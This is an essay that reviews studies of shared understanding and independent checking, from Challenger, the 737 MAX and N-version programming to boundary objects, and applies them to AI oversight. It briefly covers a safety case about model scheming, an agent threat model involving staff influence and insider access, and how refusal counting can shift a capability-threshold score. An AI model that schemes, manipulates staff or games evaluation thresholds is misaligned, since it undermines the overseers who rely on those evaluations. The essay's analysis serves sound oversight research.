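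In a later study, *‘The formula that killed Wall Street’*, MacKenzie and Spears use the term "evaluation culture" for a set of practices, preferences and beliefs about how to value financial products. This is close to a technological frame. MacKenzie had avoided the term in 2011, partly because it could suggest that people acted only from belief and habit when many also acted from self-interest.

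### A risk that engineers and managers accepted together

By contrast, the people responsible for the space shuttle mostly agreed for years before Challenger was lost in January 1986. Morton Thiokol made the shuttle's booster rockets in segments, with rubber O-rings to seal the joints against hot gas. The designers did not expect gas to damage the rings, but from 1981 engineers sometimes found that it had.

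In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how Thiokol's engineers and managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center responded each time they discovered damage to the joint. They studied the damage, calculated that the joint still had a margin of safety, and recorded the risk as acceptable. Similar damage on a later flight no longer surprised them, and they could accept slightly worse damage by extending their earlier argument slightly. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance.

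Vaughan had expected to find managers breaking safety rules to keep to the schedule, but concluded that they had largely followed the rules. She thought schedule pressure had shaped what everyone considered reasonable, so nobody had to choose knowingly between safety and the timetable. Some people did have serious doubts. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in an internal memo that the problem with the joint could cost lives. But a few weeks later Thiokol told NASA that it was safe to keep flying while the company worked on a solution.

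The agreement broke down on the evening before the launch, with unusual cold forecast. In a conference call, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. After that launch, they had found the worst leakage of gas past a ring. Marshall's managers challenged the evidence because gas had also leaked on a much warmer flight. During a break that Thiokol requested, a senior manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers and reversed the recommendation. The senior NASA officials who made the final decision never heard about the objection, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

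Vaughan argues that the engineers and managers in that evening's dispute shared a technical culture that required numerical evidence, though the dispute can easily look like a mismatch between cautious engineers and reckless managers. The engineers had helped establish that damaged rings were acceptable, so their new position looked inconsistent, and they lacked the data to defend it. If she is right, the two groups understood each other fairly well, and their shared history made it harder for the engineers to win the argument.

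The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, saw more disagreement. He reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. However, he collected these figures after the accident, when engineers may have become more pessimistic. Commercial pressure also remains a strong explanation for Thiokol's final reversal, because NASA was a vital customer. But pressure on one evening can't explain why engineers had accepted damaged rings for years. Shared error best explains that, and people who had taken no part in the earlier decisions would have been more likely to notice it.

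### Why these investigations prove less than they seem to

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an obscure nineteenth-century war and told some of them how it had ended. When he asked this group to judge the possible outcomes as if they did not know the ending, they still rated the one they had been told as more likely than the other readers did.

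Documents from the time offer some protection against hindsight, but a reader who knows what failed also knows which documents to look for. The House committee calls the 2015 question about a single sensor "remarkably prophetic". The committee had an estimated 600,000 pages of records to search, and engineers on a large project raise many concerns about problems that never occur. To judge how much attention the question deserved in 2015, a researcher would need to know how many equally alarming questions Boeing's engineers asked about parts that never failed.

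As with the field studies of office software, there are few comparison cases. Boeing made the same assumptions about pilots on all its models, and most aviation regulators delegate some checking to manufacturers. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that this system had averaged only one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Neither practice is enough to predict a disaster. But nobody asks investigators to study planes that flew without problems even though a function changed late and the regulator's understanding of it was outdated.

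Thiokol's engineers made the same mistake with their own data. They looked for a link between cold and ring damage using only the flights with damaged rings, and the link looked weak. The presidential commission added the flights without damage and found that all four launches at 63°F (17°C) or below had ring damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F (19°C) or above.

The day before the Lion Air MAX crash in October 2018, a different crew flew the same plane with the same sensor fault. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the others how to cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain's log entry did not mention cutting the power, so the next crew lacked a useful clue. Comparing these unusually similar flights provides a lot of evidence about how pilots respond but very little about whether a mismatch between Boeing and the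 FAA caused the crash.

An investigation's scope also affects which causes it emphasises. The NTSB's chairman stressed that its report on assumptions did not analyse the pilots' actions, which was the job of Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators. The Joint Authorities Technical Review covered only the flight controls. Counting how often each cause appears in such reports would therefore be a poor way to compare the importance of the causes.

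### What applies to AI

The late change to MCAS has a parallel in AI, where a developer can add tools or training after an evaluator has finished testing. The simulator tests are also a warning, because a model that handles one fault well may behave differently when several things go wrong at once. A developer could easily repeat the rating agencies' mistake in a safety case. Suppose a company has three filters that each miss 1% of dangerous requests. Its safety team might multiply these rates and conclude that only one dangerous request in a million gets through all three. But if the filters rely on the same underlying model, they may all miss the same 1%.

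Normalisation of deviance might also explain why OpenAI's tests continued after staff had seen agents using the message board.

Other features of these cases apply poorly to AI. Aviation has settled categories for how severe a failure is, with numerical limits on probability. For example, Boeing had to show that a "hazardous" MCAS failure had a probability of no more than about one in ten million. AI has no agreed equivalent, so an evaluator and a regulator can more easily mean different things by "safe". Settled standards aren't sufficient, though. After the Lion Air crash, a draft FAA review found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency about MCAS but no violation of the rules.

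Air crashes are also hard to hide. Planes carry flight recorders, and international rules give government investigators a right to take part. But the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack needed OpenAI's agreement. Investigators of AI incidents have less access, so they will probably find fewer mismatches than aviation investigators, even if AI companies and their regulators misunderstand each other more often.

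## Experiments on shared understanding and independent checking

Researchers can give dozens of teams the same task and check whether the teams whose members think alike do better. A single historical case like the 737 MAX doesn't allow this kind of comparison, because nobody can repeat the certification with a better-informed regulator to see whether the crashes would still happen.

Experiments have tested two opposed predictions. The first is that people with similar mental models work together better because each can anticipate what the others will do, so mismatches between engineers, evaluators and regulators should weaken oversight. The second is that people with similar mental models make the same mistakes, and a checker who thinks differently will catch more of them. In that case, getting everyone to think alike could make oversight worse.

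A fault can get through because no checker noticed it, or because a checker noticed it but nobody understood the warning. Different mental models should help checkers notice faults, while similar ones should help others understand the checkers' warnings.

### Teams that think alike

In *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, Mathieu, Goodwin and Heffner (2000) had 56 pairs of undergraduates fly missions in a computer combat simulation. Each student separately filled in grids comparing pairs of concepts, some about the task and some about teamwork, and software calculated how closely the partners' answers matched. Pairs with more similar answers, about either the task or the team, tended to work together better and perform better afterwards. Similarity had no further connection with performance once the analysis accounted for the quality of their teamwork.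 This fits the first prediction well, since it suggests that thinking alike improves performance by improving teamwork.

The effect seems to have been small. *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) lists results from a study of 56 groups, almost certainly this one, that used a similar network-based measure. Shared mental models had a correlation of 0.17 with teamwork and 0.14 with performance, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. These figures may average several measures. With only 56 pairs, chance could easily produce correlations of that size. The researchers also didn't decide at random which pairs would think alike, so abler students may have both agreed more and flown better.

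DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus's meta-analysis gives a firmer result because it combines 23 studies, with 1,511 groups and about 5,700 people. After correcting for unreliable measurement, they found a correlation of 0.33 between the similarity of team members' mental models and team performance. If both follow a bell curve, about 61 of every 100 teams with above-average similarity would also perform above average, compared with about 39 of every 100 teams with below-average similarity.

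The link with teamwork, such as planning, coordination and helping each other, was weaker and less consistent. The average correlation was 0.22, with a likely range of −0.06 to 0.50 across different kinds of study. It also depended heavily on how researchers measured similarity. The correlation was 0.31 when they used a program called Pathfinder to map how people connected ideas, and −0.05 when they used ordinary questionnaires.

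A quick survey could miss mismatched mental models in AI oversight. An evaluator and a regulator might both agree that "safety filters matter" and still disagree about whether a test with the filters off reveals anything about the product.

Better teamwork seems to explain only a small part of the link between similar mental models and performance. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found that similar mental models had an average correlation of 0.22 with teamwork and 0.33 with performance. They cite another meta-analysis that put the correlation between teamwork and performance at 0.31. If similar mental models helped only by improving teamwork, their correlation with performance would be about 0.07 (0.22 × 0.31), far below 0.33. This is a rough estimate because the figures come from different sets of studies.

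### Similar models and accurate ones

Accuracy could explain some of the rest. Researchers measure similarity by comparing team members with each other, and accuracy by comparing each member with an expert. People who understand a task correctly tend to agree about it, so a team can score high on similarity just because its members are competent.

People can also agree on something false. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus excluded studies of accuracy, so their figures can't separate the benefit of agreeing from the benefit of being right. This is a serious gap for AI oversight, because bringing a regulator's view of a model closer to the developer's will help if the developer is right, but could remove the last chance of catching a shared error like the one before the Challenger disaster.

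The theory behind the first prediction also fits some situations much better than others. According to Lim and Klein (2006), theorists expect similar mental models to help when time is short and people have little chance to talk or debate. That describes a cockpit or an operating theatre. A regulator who doesn't understand a sentence in a safety report can usually write back and ask, and may have weeks to do it. The on-call staff who responded to OpenAI's alert in June were more like the flight crews, because they had to decide quickly whether to stop a run.

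Newer work suggests that teams can partly make up for a lack of shared understanding. *Conditioning team cognition* (2023), a meta-analysis, found that team cognition, the way knowledge is organised among a team's members, matters most when little else supports good performance. Possible substitutes include the team's composition, leadership, structure and technology. If this also holds between organisations, a good reporting form or an agreed pass mark could partly replace a shared mental model.

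However, "team cognition" covers much more than similar mental models. Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017) note that an earlier review found more than 50 terms for versions of the idea. Some of these terms describe knowing who knows what, which is quite different from thinking alike and may be more useful to a regulator.

### Separately written programs that failed together

Computer scientists had a practical reason to test the second prediction. In N-version programming, several people separately write a program for the same job, and the computer runs every version and uses the majority result. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they disagreed too much. The method relies on the programs failing independently, so that two of them rarely fail on the same input.

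Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether this happens. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other. They accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on a million more.

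The 27 programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. Eight programs failed on two of the tests. One program from Virginia and one from Irvine failed together 325 times, compared with about two expected from their individual failure rates.

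Every shared fault in the early analysis affected programs from both universities, so studying at different universities gave the students no obvious protection. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact mathematics but can go wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for either mistake. When they asked the programmers which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar, so the programmers may have made the same mistakes, despite working separately, because they struggled with the same things.

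Separating checkers is therefore not enough to make them independent. Two AI evaluators who never speak to each other could both forget to test a model in a language other than English, or underestimate what it can do with better tools. They might have to differ in training, methods or access to stop missing the same faults.

A second program was still useful, because in about 80% of the individual failures the other 26 programs were all correct. However, one unreliable program accounted for half of all the failures. Knight and Leveson also warned against generalising from one application, and their programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Despite these limits, supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained of inaccurate statements about their work.

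Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that people's lives depend on. Failures at the required level of reliability are too rare to measure, and Butler and Finelli don't think the informal arguments for independence are strong enough to replace measurement.

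N-version programming used to be expensive because somebody had to pay for every version. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with it again now that language models write code cheaply. Knight and Leveson's result is a good reason for developers to be cautious about this, and about using AI to check AI. If one model writes all the versions, or grades all the safety tests, its mistakes will probably overlap even more than those of the 27 students in their experiment.

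### Facts that only one person knows

Even when people know different things, they often don't share what they know. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points, while each of the others had four. When every member read all the information, 83% of the 18 groups chose A.

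In the other 38 groups, each member read about only two of A's good points but all four of A's bad ones. Between them, the members still had every fact, and the researchers had warned everyone that other people's information might differ. Only 18% of these groups chose A.

Discussion didn't help these groups. Individual support for A fell from 25% to 20% under one way of splitting the facts, and from 21% to 17% under the other. After talking, people remembered more of the winning candidate's good points, most of which everyone had read beforehand. Stasser and Titus think this happens because a fact four people know is more likely to come up than a fact only one knows, and because people argue for whatever they already prefer.

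The researchers had expected disagreement to help by giving group members a reason to share what they knew. But groups in which two members read material favouring candidate B and two read material favouring C did no better. Seven groups found the right answer, candidate A, even though the information was split among their members, and all seven had at least two members who preferred A from the start. Similarly, an evaluator who is alone in worrying about a model might need an ally.

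A later meta-analysis by Lu and Yuan found the same problem. According to *Group decision making*, groups were eight times more likely to answer correctly when every member had all the information than when some members knew things the others didn't. This figure probably refers to odds, because an eightfold difference in probability would mean that groups with split information were right at most one time in eight.

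In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three decided which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more of their discussion on facts that everyone already knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. A meeting between a developer and a regulator could easily go wrong in the same way if they spend it on published test scores and never discuss the odd behaviour that one engineer saw during training.

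People seem to make better use of their differences when they agree on how to work together. In a series of experiments, van Ginkel (2007) found that groups made better decisions when their members shared the view that they should exchange and combine what each of them knew. Such people can still disagree about the problem itself, which partly reconciles the two predictions. An evaluator and an engineer may catch more faults if they keep different ideas about how a model could fail, while each expects the other to know something important.

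Familiarity may also help. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked groups to identify the suspect in a crime. Groups of strangers did best when everybody had the same evidence, but groups in which at least two people knew each other did best when each member held different clues. The strangers mostly combined their opinions, while people who knew each other pooled their information. Oversight is usually more like the second case, because developers, evaluators and regulators each hold different information. This is a reason to let evaluators get to know a developer's staff, even though they may lose some independence.

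In most of these experiments, people differed in the facts they had. Differences in frames could be harder to overcome, because someone can mention the crucial fact and still be misunderstood. *Negotiated Belief Structures and Decision Performance* (Walsh, Henderson and Deighton, 1988) distinguishes a group's coverage, the range of considerations its members' beliefs take in, from its consensus, the extent to which those beliefs agree. It also distinguishes the coverage members bring to a discussion from the coverage the group uses. Adding a checker with unusual beliefs increases the coverage members bring, but does not necessarily increase the coverage the group uses.

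### When a different checker is worth having

Suppose two checkers examine an AI model and each misses 20% of its faults. If they think so much alike that they miss exactly the same faults, 20% go undetected. If their misses are independent, only 4% (0.2 × 0.2) go undetected.

Suppose the developer understands and acts on every finding from the like-minded pair, but acts on a finding from the independent pair only with probability *u*. The independent pair then gets 0.96*u* of the faults fixed, compared with 0.80 for the like-minded pair, so it does better only if *u* is above about 83%. If the developer misunderstands or ignores one in five of the independent pair's findings, the company would be safer with the like-minded pair.

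The answer depends a lot on the share of faults, *m*, that each checker misses. The like-minded pair finds 1 − *m* of the faults and the independent pair finds 1 − *m*², so *u* must exceed (1 − *m*)/(1 − *m*²), which simplifies to 1/(1 + *m*).

| Each checker misses | Like-minded pair finds | Independent pair finds | *u* must be above about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 99.75% | 95% |
| 20% | 80% | 96% | 83% |
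| 50% | 50% | 75% | 67% |
| 80% | 20% | 36% | 56% |

A second opinion adds little when checkers are nearly perfect, and even slight difficulty communicating cancels the benefit. When checkers miss most faults, having checkers with different mental models is worthwhile even if the developer acts on only three in five of their findings. Nobody knows how many faults AI evaluators miss, but the failures at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that the number isn't close to zero, which favours using evaluators with different mental models.

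Knight and Leveson's programmers were far from independent, and real checkers probably tend to miss the same faults too, which raises the minimum *u*. If 12% of faults get past both checkers instead of 4%, *u* has to be above 91%. But a fault that two very different checkers both report should be easy to believe, which lowers the minimum. In the original example, 64% of the faults are found by both checkers and 32% by only one. If the developer always acts on the faults they both report, and *u* applies only to the rest, *u* only has to be above 50%.

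The example leaves out false alarms. Two checkers who think differently will probably raise more of them, and a developer who keeps getting them may start to ignore real alarms. The example also treats all reasons for inaction alike, although a clearer explanation would raise <i>u</i> only where the developer had misunderstood the finding.

### How far students resemble a regulator and a company

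The research on similar mental models is the hardest to apply to regulators. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus included only teams whose members shared a goal and had to cooperate to reach it. The students in the flight simulator both wanted to complete the mission, and neither had any reason to mislead the other. A company and its regulator may both want to avoid a disaster, but the company also wants to release its product and may save money by telling the regulator less.

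Success also means something different in regulation than in the flight simulator, where smooth coordination helped both partners. A regulator and a company that coordinate smoothly might approve models quickly, which would count as good performance by the company's standards. Understanding a regulator well can also help a company avoid scrutiny, as it did when Boeing employees planned how to describe MCAS. The correlation of 0.33 comes from cooperative teams, so it can't be used to estimate how much a shared mental model would improve regulation, and the effect could even be negative. The figure applies better to engineers and safety teams inside one developer, though they too can disagree about a launch date.

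Stasser and Titus's result probably applies beyond student groups. Their students had nothing to hide, and each group had every fact it needed among its members, yet most groups chose the wrong candidate. Groups whose members have a reason to keep secrets should do worse. But the students had a single conversation with people who had no authority over them. A regulator can demand documents, ask the same question several times and set a deadline for the answer, and any of these could bring out facts that an ordinary discussion would miss.

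Knight and Leveson's experiment needs the fewest changes to apply here, because its programmers didn't have to cooperate. They made the same mistakes because they found the same things difficult, and that could happen to an engineer and a regulator whatever their interests are. The amount of overlap might be quite different, though, because the programmers had all studied programming and worked from the same specification, while a government lawyer and an AI engineer have very different training and may miss different things. Outside evaluators who used to work for the developers they test would probably share many more mistakes with them.

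## Studies of documents and tools shared between groups

A shared document or tool that each group can use in its own way can help people understand an evaluator's findings without requiring them all to think alike. Sociologists call this a boundary object. They first described the idea in a study of a zoology museum, and researchers have only recently applied it to AI oversight.

### A museum that ran without agreement

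*Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) examined how the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California, worked between 1907 and 1939. The people involved wanted different things from it. Annie Alexander, a rich amateur naturalist, founded the museum and paid for its building, staff and expeditions to record California's wildlife before farms and towns replaced it. Its first director, Joseph Grinnell, was developing a theory of how changing environments drive evolution, so he needed specimens from the same places over many decades. Amateur collectors enjoyed the expeditions and hoped to help conservation. Trappers wanted money, and the university's administrators cared about funding and prestige.

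All these people worked with the same specimens, field notes and maps. Star and Griesemer define a boundary object as something flexible enough to suit each group's needs but robust enough to remain recognisably the same thing. For example, the amateurs' maps of California showed campsites and trails, while the biologists' maps were shaded to show ecological zones, but both had the same outline, so the two groups could discuss the same place using different maps.

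Star and Griesemer found four kinds of boundary object at the museum and said there are probably others. The AI examples in the table are only suggestions.

| Kind | At the museum | Possible equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Repository: an ordered collection from which each group takes what it needs | The library of specimens | A public database of test results, such as Evaluation Cards |
| Ideal type: a description vague enough to fit many cases | The concept of a species | The concept of a "frontier model" |
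| Coincident boundaries: one outline with different contents | The state of California | One named model, as an engineer and a lawyer each describe it |
| Standardised form: the same questions for everyone | The form that collectors filled in for each animal | An incident report |

Grinnell had strict but simple rules for preserving animals, labelling them and taking notes. Collectors had to record where and when they caught an animal and describe its habitat. They could do this without knowing anything about evolution or accepting Grinnell's theory. Star and Griesemer conclude that "consensus is not necessary for cooperation".

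The museum still needed people to follow its rules, and a form could not guarantee that they would. Alexander complained in a letter that it was almost impossible to stop trappers from hitting animals on the head, which broke the skulls, and that the trappers resented having to skin animals as carefully as the museum wanted. The museum mostly handled such differences by paying for what it wanted.

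Star and Griesemer describe their analysis as suggestive rather than conclusive. The archives contained much more about the director and the patron than about the collectors and trappers, whose complaints may have gone unrecorded. The study also doesn't compare the museum with one that failed, so it can't show whether this one succeeded because of its shared objects or because Alexander kept funding it.

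Oversight also differs from museum work in the harm a misunderstanding can do. A trapper who handed over an intact skull could believe anything about ecology without harming the research. But oversight ends in a decision about a model, and a regulator who misreads a test result may make the wrong one. The groups therefore have to agree on whatever that decision depends on, even if they agree on little else.

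### Vocabulary, meaning and interests

The management researcher Paul Carlile studied what groups need from a shared object when they differ in more than vocabulary. In *The Dynamics of Firm Knowledge and Competitive Advantage* (2004), he describes three kinds of boundary between specialists, which he calls syntactic, semantic and pragmatic.

At a syntactic boundary, people only need a common vocabulary, such as a price or a technical specification, to exchange information. If an evaluator reports a score and the regulator knows which test it came from, a table of results may be enough. At a semantic boundary, something new has made familiar words ambiguous. "The model" is one example, now that a network can use tools and run for days. A shared document then has to help each group learn what the others mean.

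At a pragmatic boundary, the groups' interests conflict. A finding that protects the public may cost the developer a month of sales, and both sides may understand this. A useful document would show them the trade-offs and give them something to negotiate over, but one of them will probably still have to give something up. Carlile thinks the worst failures happen when people respond to this kind of boundary by only passing on more information. For example, the fire crews who avoided writing "arson" on their reports already understood the word, so they did not need a better definition.

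Carlile illustrates the framework with the market for passenger-jet engines. In the early 1990s General Electric began selling engines at cost and making its money from servicing them. It needed engines that were easy to service, so it had maintenance staff work with the design engineers and press for changes. Its rival Pratt & Whitney, which had led the market through the 1980s, bought service companies but did not change its engines or organisation much. It could make money servicing General Electric's engines but usually lost money servicing its own. Within a decade General Electric went from a distant third to first.

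This example fits the framework well, but it can't show that managing boundaries caused the success, since airlines may simply have liked the low prices. Carlile's more detailed research took place inside companies. For *A Pragmatic View of Knowledge and Boundaries* (2002), he observed four departments that depended on each other to create and make a high-volume product, and found that specialised knowledge was both a source of new ideas and a barrier to them. *Transferring, Translating, and Transforming* (2004) describes a collaborative engineering tool used in the early stages of designing a vehicle. He used these cases to develop and illustrate his ideas rather than test them. Departments in a company also share a boss who can settle their disputes, which a developer and a regulator don't have.

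Beth Bechky's 2003 study of a factory, *Sharing Meaning Across Occupational Communities*, found that engineers, technicians and assemblers misunderstood each other partly because engineers thought about the product through drawings, while assemblers knew it as a machine they built by hand. Pointing to an actual part often helped more than another verbal explanation. Similarly, a regulator might learn more from watching a model attempt a task than from reading its score. But a demonstration can also mislead, because one impressive success doesn't show how often the model fails.

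### Limits of the idea

Star objected to calling something a boundary object only because different people can interpret it differently, a standard that almost any vague document could meet. In *Ceci n’est pas un objet-frontière ! Réflexions sur l’origine d’un concept* (2010), the French version of her article "This is not a boundary object", she wrote that people had concentrated on flexibility and neglected the rest of the idea. A boundary object also has a structure that suits the groups' work, and people move back and forth between a loose version that they share and more precise versions of their own. She added that the concept is not useful at every scale.

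By this standard, the phrase "safe AI" is a poor boundary object because everyone can interpret it but it is little use in their work. An incident report is a better candidate because an engineer can base a technical investigation on one line of it, an official can count it in a national total, and both can return to the same report to compare what they found.

Charlotte Lee pointed out in 2007 that a standard form is hard to design before people have settled who does what. According to *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026), Lee thought the original account depended on structure that already existed, such as the distinctive features of a bird. When a project has no such structure, people use drafts, tables and sketches to argue about what the work is and how to divide it. Lee called these boundary negotiating artifacts. A later study found teams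 from several disciplines using literature reviews, wikis, charts and summary reports in this way.

AI auditing seems to be at this stage, since there is no agreement on what a rigorous audit involves. A draft audit report with the disagreements left in the margins may be more useful for now than a polished template, which could make the work look settled when the auditor and the company still have different ideas about what the audit covers.

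### Regulatory sandboxes

An AI regulatory sandbox is a supervised setting in which a company develops and tests an AI system with guidance from a regulator. It is unrelated to the sealed virtual computers, also called sandboxes, in which OpenAI tested its agents. The EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one regulatory sandbox. Two papers from overlapping teams in Luxembourg discuss how shared tools could help participants in these sandboxes.

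Deckenbrunnen and colleagues present a theory but no new data. They treat a company's AI system and the legal requirements that apply to it as boundary objects. One person may read a requirement as a technical specification, while others read it as a legal obligation or a benchmark to pass. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues argue that some legal uncertainty is useful, because a company and a regulator who have to work out what "human oversight" means for a real product will learn things that could improve the rules. In their view, standards that fix the meaning too early remove that opportunity.

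Negotiation may not produce the best interpretation, because the company will often know much more about the technology and have more money to spend on making its case. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues acknowledge this danger and say it is not yet clear how well ideas about boundary objects apply to regulation. Their advice would also leave companies unsure for longer about what the law requires.

In the other paper, *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making*, Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) describe a software tool they built. It has a catalogue of tests, a program to run them, a dashboard that everyone involved can see and comment on, and an automatic report. The team showed it to people at technology events and revised it over three rounds.

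The team first presented the idea informally to ten people at a conference, and only the technical people really understood it. The team then built a prototype and showed it to 40 people at an AI festival and 60 at a workshop that included national regulators. Participants said it was still too focused on technical testing, which some companies in a sandbox would not need, and that many users would need help working out what kind of system they had. The team added a form for describing the system and checklists for lower-risk products. At the next year's conference, they showed this version to 30 people in a session and 40 more in individual conversations, and both technical and non-technical people liked it.

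Only one of the groups the tool was meant to bridge could follow it, and the designers learned this by showing it to the others. Similarly, if engineers alone draft a reporting form for AI companies, it will probably reflect their own ideas about what matters.

The rest of the paper proposes six phases, from before a company applies to after it leaves the sandbox, and assigns tasks in each phase to the company, the technical experts and the regulator. Nobody has tried this in a working sandbox. The feedback came from short demonstrations, and the designers recorded it in their own notes. It may be too positive, because people are often polite about a free tool when talking to its inventor.

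Landa-Oregi and colleagues conclude that the main problem in sandboxes is a lack of shared understanding rather than a lack of information. Their description of the participants also suggests more mundane problems, since they report that national regulators have little or no technical expertise in assessing AI and that experts spend a great deal of time combining tests and compiling results by hand. A regulator could address the lack of expertise by hiring engineers, and software that saves the experts time would be valuable even if everybody already understood each other.

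Accuracy figures need context. An object detector that is 99% accurate might be fine in a security camera that sends alerts, but unacceptable in a self-driving car that has to spot pedestrians. A dashboard can show everyone the same 99% without showing which use each reader has in mind.

### One company's safety case in another company's hands

A safety case ought to be a good boundary object because engineers can supply its evidence, evaluators can look for flaws in its argument, and an executive can use it to make a decision. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* includes a trial of whether a developer can also pass a safety case to a customer.

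Four people with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy spent 12 weeks examining whether a robot maker could rely on a safety case published by Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind had argued in it that Gemini 2.5 was not capable of causing severe harm through scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. The team imagined a company called RobotCorp, which makes robots that work beside people in places such as car factories. Its chief executive wants to write the robots' software with a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5.

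DeepMind's safety case could not support RobotCorp's use of the model, for three reasons. It covered the model's use inside Google and assumed Google's own oversight, which a customer does not have. It also left "severe harm" undefined. Reviewers took the term to mean more than $1 billion of damage, whereas RobotCorp wanted to keep losses from faulty code below $10 million. On that reading, a $100 million accident would be ten times RobotCorp's limit and still not count as severe. Finally, both DeepMind's researchers and the outside reviewers had identified objections that nobody had resolved.

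The $1 billion figure shows that two groups can agree on a phrase without noticing that they mean different things by it. A developer and its customer could both sign a statement that the model "cannot cause severe harm" while disagreeing a hundredfold about how much harm counts as severe. RobotCorp's team found the problem only because it tried to use the phrase for a decision of its own, and it then replaced the phrase with a figure.

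The team narrowed its plan so that only product-development staff would use the agent, and designed additional controls. It eventually moved from asking whether to deploy the agent to asking whether to invest in more controls and evidence. When it compared its argument with a government report on risks from human employees, it noticed dangers it had missed, such as the agent influencing staff or helping an outsider get into the company's systems.

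These changes seem sensible, but the company was fictional, so the trial could not show whether they made anyone safer. The team members played the roles of expert and decision-maker themselves, and had no evidence on whether the new controls would work. One of the researchers had also led the earlier critical review of DeepMind's safety case, so a different team might have been less inclined to find fault with it.

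The researchers recommend that AI developers give customers a safety case for the model as a component, as suppliers of safety-critical parts for cars and railways do. The safety case would list the conditions under which its argument holds, the known ways the model can fail, and the exact configuration tested. This would help outside evaluators as much as customers, since both need to know which of the developer's protections an argument depends on. But developers might resist, because a precise list of conditions would make it easier to blame them if one turned out to be wrong.

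### A public list of judgement calls

Regulators need to know about a company's choices as well as its measurements. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers have to decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. The EU's Code of Practice calls for justification at certain steps but leaves companies a lot of freedom over what to disclose and how to describe it.

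One of Martino Lena's examples comes from OpenAI's tests of what its GPT-6 Astra model could do. Astra sometimes refused a dangerous task, and a refusal does not show whether the model could have completed it. OpenAI counted these refusals as successes because it preferred to overestimate the model's abilities rather than miss one. Martino Lena thinks this is defensible, and OpenAI did disclose it. But the report on the model did not present it as a judgement about which mistake would be worse, so a reader could easily take it for a technical detail.

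She proposes that the EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, maintain a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life where companies have to make such judgements. Each company would record its decision at each point and the principles behind it. The office could compare companies and ask outliers to explain their decisions, but it would not dictate what they decide.

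The taxonomy would be a kind of standardised form, and like Grinnell's, it would not require agreement about the underlying theory. But Grinnell's collectors recorded facts, such as where they had caught an animal, while companies using the taxonomy would give reasons for their decisions. Reasons are harder to check, and a company's lawyers can write plausible ones afterwards. The most useful entries might be the factual ones, such as how the company counted refusals and what the score would have been with a different counting method.

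Nobody has tried the taxonomy yet, and none of the studies above measured whether a shared document or tool improved oversight. The closest evidence is the feedback on the sandbox software and the gaps the RobotCorp team found. A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could remove some important details from real test reports, give the reports to half of a group of officials in the usual format and to the other half in a shared form, and count how many missing details each half noticed.

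### A capability threshold read three ways

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has promised to take action, such as adding safeguards or delaying a release. Thresholds are common in AI companies' published safety policies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with such policies. The term is a good candidate for a boundary object because engineers, evaluators and regulators all use it.

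Suppose a company promises to strengthen its safeguards before releasing any model that can complete at least 50% of a set of hacking tasks. Given 50 tasks, its new model completes 23, fails 21 and refuses 6. The company counts the refusals as failures and reports that the model "scored 46%, below the capability threshold".

The engineer thinks of the threshold as a deadline. Since new versions usually score higher, a score of 46% means the stronger safeguards have to be ready for the next version.

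The evaluator takes the threshold to apply to the model's true ability, which the test can only estimate. With 50 tasks, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 60%. The evaluator also worries about the refusals. Leaving them out gives a score of 52% (23 out of 44), and counting them as successes, as OpenAI did with Astra, gives 58% (29 out of 50), both above the threshold.

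The regulator thinks the threshold separates safe models from dangerous ones, and takes the report to mean that this model is safe.

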